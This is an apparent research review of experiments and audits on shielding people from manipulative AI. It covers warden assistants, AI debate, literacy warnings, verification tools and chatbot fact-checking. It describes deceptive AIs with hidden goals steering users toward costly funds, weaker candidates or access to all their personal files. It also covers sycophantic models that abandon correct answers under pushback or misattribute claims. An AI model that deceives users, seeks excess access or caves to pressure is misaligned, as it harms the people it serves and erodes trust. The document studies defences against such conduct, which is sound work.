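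The shifts of 12 and 15 points are close to effects found in experiments, but real shifts probably fade more slowly than the rule assumes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which means roughly 80% is kept each week if fading is steady. At that rate, belief would settle 15 points below its start in the first case and 105 points above it in the second. A rise of 105 points is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule must fail at some point. Its weakest assumption is that effects add up, with the tenth hostile conversation moving belief as far as the first.

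### Whether the effects add up

The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues provides some evidence on protection during conversations with a deceptive AI. They used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further than the other group's.

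This is only weak evidence against addition. The overall effect was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a doubling. The chatbot's remarks on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation, while a fake financial adviser would talk about money for much longer.

Repetition may also put people off. Participants with the covert persuader rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they used it about as much as other participants used theirs during the experiment.

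Other results are mixed. Costello and colleagues found that debunking dialogues worked about as well on people who recalled hearing many counterarguments, so earlier arguments do not seem to weaken later ones. Corrections given right after a deception reduced belief more than debunking alone, but those participants had just learned that the AI might have misled them. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give the same people several long hostile conversations and several corrections, varying the number of each.

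### A second AI that privately warns the user

In May 2026, Wachowiak and colleagues published the experiment closest to a working guardian assistant. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions while talking with an AI, in conversations of about ten turns. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests, and in the other two it was honest.

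Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private notes. It could not block or change the other AI's messages. Its instructions were to stay silent unless it detected clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or growing pressure after the user resisted, and then to write two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion.

Without a warden, the deceptive AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time.

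| Decision | What the deceptive AI wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| Setting up a website | Access to all the user's personal files | 39 points |
| Pitching a plan to a board | A risky plan with worse prospects | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points, not statistically significant |

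The warden did best where it could point to something specific. In the website task, it told a participant that the AI was asking for every personal file when the project needed only one folder. In the investment task, it told someone who had worked out the best fund to stick to their calculations. Choosing between job candidates involves more judgment, and an argument for the weaker candidate can look like ordinary disagreement. But each figure in the table is based on only a few decisions, so the differences between tasks are uncertain.

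The 65.4% also overstates how often the AI changed someone's mind. Some people would have picked the risky plan or the weaker candidate anyway, and there was no comparison group that made the decisions without talking to an AI. The comparison between people with and without a warden does not have this problem.

The experiment measured single decisions at the end of short conversations. It did not measure what participants believed afterward, and it included no follow-up. Someone could turn down the expensive fund and still think the broker was honest, which would leave them vulnerable to the next offer.

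### False alarms

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one.

The errors were worst in the hiring and investment tasks. The warden often mistook a normal discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. In one investment conversation, it became suspicious because the honest AI was "consistently emphasizing Anchor", which was the best fund. The errors did less harm in the website task, because users who became cautious usually suggested a narrower option, such as pasting the text the AI needed. In the board task, when the AI was honest, people with a warden chose the better plan more often than people without one.

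Half of the conversations in this experiment were hostile. In everyday life most advisers are honest, so the loss of 8.6 points would matter more, relative to the gain of 35, than it did here. If a warden with the same error rates watched 100 conversations, one of them hostile, it would on average prevent 0.35 bad decisions and spoil about 8.5 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is hostile.

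A manipulated decision is often more harmful than a false alarm. Losing one's savings is far worse than picking the second-best fund. With one hostile adviser in 100, the warden would be worth having if a manipulated decision did about 24 times as much damage as a false alarm. An assistant could therefore watch closely when someone is about to send money to a stranger and stay out of restaurant choices. It could also follow the website example and suggest a safer way to do what the adviser wants, rather than suggesting that the user refuse.

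Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. That trust helps when the warden is right, but the warden's mistakes do more harm if people follow them too.

### Simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations about 14 kinds of decision, with another language model playing the user. The warden cut the deceptive AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut the rate of good outcomes with honest advisers by 14.8 percentage points. Wardens much weaker than the deceptive AI also gave substantial protection.

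In a simulation that compared two kinds of warning, the deceptive AI's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain what was wrong than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk.

Simulated users are a poor guide to how often people would be manipulated. On the four decisions from the human experiment, they were harder to manipulate than people, and on three of the four they followed the warden's advice far more closely. Each model also tended to repeat the same choice, while people's choices varied. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare designs, not to estimate how vulnerable people are. The value of an explanation, for instance, still needs to be tested on people because they might skim it.

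### Hearing two AIs argue

In a two-sided debate, one AI argues for a claim, another argues against it, and the person decides. This setup doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, and usually compare it with a single AI arguing for one side.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in another 448, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AIs could cite reference sources, and participants could ask questions.

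Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The figure for one AI is an average of two opposite effects, which the paper's results for smaller groups make it possible to separate:

| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI, for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two AIs, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

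People were 70% accurate when they heard an honest AI argue against one defending a falsehood, compared with 37% when they heard only the dishonest AI. People who heard only the honest AI were 84% accurate. An assistant that argued against every adviser would therefore make people less accurate when the adviser was right. By these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if about three in ten advisers or more were wrong.

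Debate helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning right answers. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one AI. People were not reliably better at giving up wrong answers in debates than in sessions with one AI.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but did not improve among those who talked with one AI (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it, so debate may have weakened wrong beliefs more than it established right ones.

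Combining the independent votes of small groups raised accuracy further, from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. For a large decision, it might help if a guardian assistant suggested that the user ask a few friends separately. Passing the decision to another AI looks less promising. GPT-5.2 judged more accurately after reading debates, but several other models did not, and some small ones became less accurate.

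Both experiments gave the two sides the same model and the same amount of space, but a hostile persuader that had been talking to someone for months would have a large head start. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan talked with a persuading AI and a second AI, and their attitudes changed less when the second AI remained unconvinced. A guardian assistant could help just by disagreeing, but a hostile operator could also add a second AI that pretends to be persuaded.

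### Warnings and training before the conversation

Warning users before a conversation is much simpler than having a guardian assistant monitor it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked with an AI that tried to change their view on housing or another political subject.

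The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The change was modest even without the warning, so the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

The warden reduced the deceptive AI's success by a similar proportion, about 54%. A political opinion and an investment decision are too different for a fair comparison, but the similarity raises the question of how much of the warden's effect came from its advice, since private notes about manipulation also serve as a warning. Wachowiak and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the warden's presence, its alerts or the content of its advice reduced the deception of real users. An experiment could test this by giving one group a warden and another a short warning.

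Every AI in the warning experiments was trying to persuade, so the results do not show whether the warning would also make people resist good advice. The warning did not reliably lower trust in AI, which is a good sign. However, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning that ChatGPT was politically biased made its corrections of economic misconceptions 28% less effective.

Protection that makes people skeptical of everyone loses a good part of its value when they talk to a deceptive AI repeatedly. In the invented example with three hostile conversations a week, belief settled 42 points above its start. If a warning halved the effect of the hostile conversations and left the correction alone, belief would settle only 6 points above its start. If the warning halved the effect of the correction too, belief would settle 21 points above.

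*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which the player acts as a language model and goes through the stages of its training. The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked with an AI that asked for a charity donation, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while favoring certain ones.

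Players had 42% lower odds than untrained participants of doing what the AI wanted, a result that was only just statistically significant. If half of untrained participants agreed, about 37% of players would. Agreement was lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so players seem to have become more resistant in general. They may also have been more discerning, since among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than other participants did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 compared with $61). This is weak evidence, because the averages cover only people who paid, and those people may have differed between the groups.

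### Tools for checking what an AI says

A checking tool responds to a particular claim, so it could in principle make people more discerning instead of just more suspicious. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, describes an experiment in which 477 people thought they were helping test a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt and received false information, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

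*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment with four groups. One group saw an icon warning that the answer might be wrong, one had to click a button to check the answer before going on, one could click a button to check it if they wished, and one had no tool. The icon did not make people more skeptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and nearly half of the people with the optional button clicked it.

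People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the results from the optional button could exaggerate its effect. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true from false. The chatbot also only gave wrong answers and did not argue when someone checked them.

The more conversational the chatbot was, the more credible people found its false answers. A deceptive AI can easily be conversational, and it can also discourage checking by citing reputable names. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that people were less likely to verify an AI search result when its sources looked credible. Prompts to verify did not make them check more often. Instead of prompting the user to check, a guardian assistant should probably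 check important claims itself and show the user what it found.

### AI fact-checks of headlines

In an early test of AI fact-checks, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its assessments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less.

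Models have improved since then and can now search the web. But in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, DeVerna and others still advise caution in using chatbots to verify political claims. They think giving a model a curated database of evidence is more promising, though the database would have to cover many subjects and stay up to date. It would also contain nothing about a private investment offer or an online partner.

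In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a month-long study of 67 people, participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real, then discussed them with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Their accuracy rose by 21% during these discussions. The researchers had first removed six of the 55 news items because the system got them wrong, so the study didn't test how participants would respond to those errors.

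The study also had people judge new items alone just after talking with the AI. Their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, which the researchers take as a sign of dependence. The evidence is mixed, though, because accuracy in the test before each conversation did not change reliably, and everyone used the AI, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. At the least, a month of practice with an accurate AI did not teach them to spot fakes, so they would still have needed its help with new ones.

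### Which of the three tasks each experiment tests

| Protection | What participants faced | Outcome | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking dialogue | A false belief they already held | Belief | Correction |
| AI fact-check | A true or false headline | Judgment of the headline | Correction |
| Warden | A deceptive or honest AI | One decision | Help during manipulation |
| Two-sided debate | One AI on each side | One answer | Help during manipulation |
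| Warning or training | A persuading AI | An opinion or a payment | Help during manipulation, in part |
| Verification tool | An AI giving false information | Trust in the information | Help during manipulation, in part |
| Correction after deception | A false claim from minutes earlier | Belief | Repair, under easy conditions |

Only the warden had to do all of the second task: notice manipulation, decide whether to speak, and get the user to listen. In a debate, both sides speak every time, so neither has to detect manipulation. Warnings and training leave users to detect it themselves, and a verification tool works only if the user thinks to use it.

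The debunking trials are better evidence in other ways, because they involved far more people than the warden experiment, recorded beliefs before and after the conversation, and in some cases surveyed the same people again weeks later. But their effects can't be compared directly with the warden's, because they measured beliefs and the warden experiment measured decisions. A fall of 12 belief points may or may not change what someone does, and someone may make a good decision while still holding the false belief. An experiment could measure both by asking participants what they think of the adviser and the offer after they decide, and again a month later.

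Repair has been tested the least. None of these experiments includes a user who still trusts a fraudster after sending them money.

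## How assistants in everyday use handle false beliefs

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the AI its task and recruited people to talk with it. Someone who mentions a false belief to ChatGPT at home gets a response under the company's ordinary settings, and can leave if the answer is annoying. Two other kinds of evidence cover that situation. Auditors put test questions to the chatbots people use and grade the answers, and researchers study public records of people asking an AI to check something.

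### False stories from foreign governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an audit that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

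An answer counted as a debunk only if it began by answering correctly or challenging the false premise, analyzed the claim accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. By that standard, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six got the monastery question right. So a chatbot can contradict a user without being told to debunk.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines. For this comparison, it counted only complete failures, such as an answer that repeated the story unchallenged, or a first page of results where every relevant link did. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their results failed more often, and Bing's summaries did not debunk most of the stories.

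The audit is too small to rank the chatbots. Each answered 30 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points, or more, because the questions came in pairs. Some answers were also hard to grade. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. But in the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of its products' "failed" answers gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions.

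Chatbots may have improved since June 2025, when NewsGuard (2025) audited 11 of them on false claims in the news. The chatbots debunked the claims in 60% of 330 answers and repeated false information in 28%. But the two audits used different claims, chatbots and grading rules. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin and English, and concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to be exposed to such claims.

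New claims are probably a bigger problem for a guardian assistant. Some of the stories in NPR's audit had been circulating for months, so reliable sources had time to respond. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims just before it publishes its own articles about them. It found multiple errors, including AI-generated political banners that models identified as real, and it warns against relying on chatbots during breaking news. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. A hostile persuader who invents a story for one victim creates those conditions.

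Audits show what a product does without a researcher's instructions, which the debunking trials cannot. But nobody who believed the false stories read the answers, so a high score does not show that the chatbots would change anyone's mind. The results also go out of date quickly. For example, after NPR told Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

### When the user disagrees

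In its audit, NPR put each question to a chatbot once. Someone who believes the story may object to the answer, which exposes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can strengthen this tendency.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which tested up to 33 models. The best answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some ended up agreeing with falsehoods, for example by denying that carbon dioxide is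 the biggest cause of climate change.

*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that sustained pressure from users lowered models' accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement. For example, a model that started with 90% of its answers right and lost 33 points would have given up a little over a third of its right answers, most of them as soon as the user objected, and kept the rest despite the invented evidence.

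Backing down when a user objects is a serious fault in an assistant that is supposed to correct people, because someone with a false belief is likely to object. The debunking trials mostly avoided this problem by instructing the model to persuade. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so it may state the facts correctly once and then take them back.

How often models give in when challenged depends heavily on the test, so a single "sycophancy rate" for AI would mean little. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), one small model changed 38.6% of the answers tested after objections that gave no reason, while a second changed 10.7% and a third 0.8%.

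Even a simple objection can sway an assistant. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. On average, the models gave sycophantic answers 58% of the time when the user simply stated a wrong answer, 45% when the user claimed authority, and 40% when the user said that other people agreed.

The most worrying result for a guardian assistant comes from *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether six models could tell honest statements from deceptive ones. Pressure toward the wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 6.3 points on average, almost entirely because they missed more of the deceptive statements. OpenAI's o3 recognized 73% of these without pressure and 55% with it, and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 45% to 22%. A user who keeps defending a fraudster they trust would put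 the same kind of pressure on an assistant. Newer models may hold up better, but a developer should test this before relying on one.

An assistant that never changed its answer would also be dangerous, since users are sometimes right, as they were when Gemini denied Charlie Kirk's death. An assistant needs to respond to evidence without giving in when a user merely insists. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when someone asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. That request does not suggest which answer the user wants. A guardian assistant could likewise respond to an objection by checking its sources again before deciding whether to change its answer.

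### Long conversations and friendly chatbots

Sycophancy often gets worse as a conversation continues. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that all three small models it tested were more sycophantic when a user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than in just one. But in *Talked Out of the Truth*, two of the five models showed less sycophancy in their written reasoning under repeated pressure, with a drop of 26 points for Grok-4.2-Reasoning.

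What a chatbot knows about the user can also affect its answers. The campaign group Global Witness tested this with two kinds of invented user in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). The Nerve reports that users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and COVID-19 received climate denial content, and that Grok called people attending the UN climate conference "globalist parasites". But Radio Free (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave a warning when it recommended climate skeptics, and that Meta AI recommended similar sources, including official climate bodies, to both kinds of user.

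Companies may make the problem worse by making chatbots friendlier. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes how Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, according to Cherwell's *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026). In the experiments in *Just the Facts*, rapport did not detectably make corrections more effective, which suggests that a guardian assistant can do without the extra warmth.

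All of these tests measured what models wrote, and none measured whether users' beliefs changed. Weeks of agreement could plausibly strengthen a false belief. A sycophantic assistant would probably argue less forcefully than the models that researchers told to promote conspiracy theories, but it could agree with the user every day. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign people an agreeable or a frank assistant for several weeks and record their beliefs before and after.

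### Fact-checks on X

On the social network X, users can ask an AI to check a claim in public by replying to a post and tagging Grok or Perplexity, and the bot answers underneath. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of the study lowered the count to 1,555,275. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

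People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which fits earlier studies that used the judgments of professional fact-checkers and ordinary people.

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

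| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

Many of the mismatches behind the bots' low scores are probably about how to grade a partly true claim, since professionals disagreed with each other more than a third of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*).

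The two bots contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, with one calling the claim true and the other calling it false. A user who asked only one bot would not have seen the disagreement. Averages can also hide periods when a bot is less accurate. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the start of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers.

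Wack and Warren studied a later sample of 47,899 requests to Grok, from January and February 2026, to see what people doubt. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts in their final sample as either true or false, and 51.4% of those as true. A second AI checked some of these verdicts and agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. People suspicious enough to ask are therefore about as likely to doubt a true post as a false one. A guardian assistant that only warned about falsehoods would leave about half of these users' doubts unanswered.

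Speed is the bots' clearest advantage. Grok typically replied within a minute. Only 3.3% of these posts displayed a note from Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections, and those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had to trust the answer or search for evidence themselves.

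Records like these show which claims people doubt, how many people ask and which bot they choose. Experiments can't show this because the researchers choose the claims and show people the answers. But the records are much weaker evidence about cause than experiments are. For example, Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who found that activity on Community Notes fell below its earlier trend in the three months after Grok's arrival on X. People may have switched to the bot, but other changes on the platform could also have caused the drop. Renault and colleagues also noticed a drop and did not claim that Grok had caused it.

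Any switch from requesting Community Notes to asking Grok would have been only partial. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 11.2% of 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about also attracted a request for a Community Note. Users seem to bring Grok many doubts that they would never have sent to the volunteers who write the notes.

### Whether people accept the answers

The records from X do not show whether anyone believed Grok's answers, so Renault and colleagues added an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, which did not happen when it came from Perplexity.

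In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their side changed their minds less. Users may soon have more reasons to suspect bias. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a test in which researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The ordinary apps refused to answer, but a hostile persuader could still quote these figures to discredit an assistant built on either model.

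Existing beliefs also affect how people judge an AI's answers. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then compared the conversations with the participants' credibility ratings. The ratings depended mainly on the person, and were higher among people who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. A positive tone and more detailed content were associated with higher credibility ratings, and references to authority with slightly less extreme attitudes.

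These are correlations, so they cannot show that a warmer or more detailed answer would persuade a skeptic, but they suggest that the people with the most to learn from ChatGPT about climate science find it least credible. Correcting their beliefs may still be possible, since the 2024 debunking dialogues also had some effect on people with little trust in AI, although those people had agreed to take part.

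### Who would choose an assistant that contradicts them

The huge number of fact-checking requests on X doesn't show strong demand for a guardian assistant. Nearly all of these users were asking about someone else's post, and people are much more comfortable asking a bot to check a stranger than to check themselves. Many already doubted the post, and some only wanted to embarrass its author. An AI that sorted the requests for Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

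People seem less eager to have their own beliefs challenged. The vast majority of visitors to the public DebunkBot site left without finishing a conversation, even though the site's purpose was clear from its name. Demand can also be low on subjects where people might welcome neutral information. Only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that they used chatbots for election information, according to Сизов.

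A frank assistant would also have to compete with agreeable ones. A Stanford study found that chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to respond affirmatively to users, according to Briefly's *Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic*. In the first two experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the AI that misled them higher than the one that corrected them. If users can easily switch products, a company that makes its assistant more willing to disagree may lose the users who most need correction.

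The party split between Grok and Perplexity might be an early sign that people choose the bot they expect to take their side. It could also have more ordinary causes, such as differences in who has heard of each product. The records from X can't show which explanation is right, because users chose which bot to ask.

The same evidence also gives some reason for hope, because people readily ask an AI to check someone they do not yet trust, and a hostile persuader is a stranger at first. A guardian assistant that checked a new adviser's claims in the first week would be doing what people already ask Grok to do. After months of contact, the user may have adopted the adviser's claims, so a warning about them would contradict the user as well. A sycophantic assistant would then probably back down, and the user might switch off a frank one.

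To test whether people want a guardian assistant, researchers could give them one for free, let them turn it off at any time, and count how many still have it on a month after its first unwelcome warning. This would be a better test than asking them, since most would probably say yes to protection in general.
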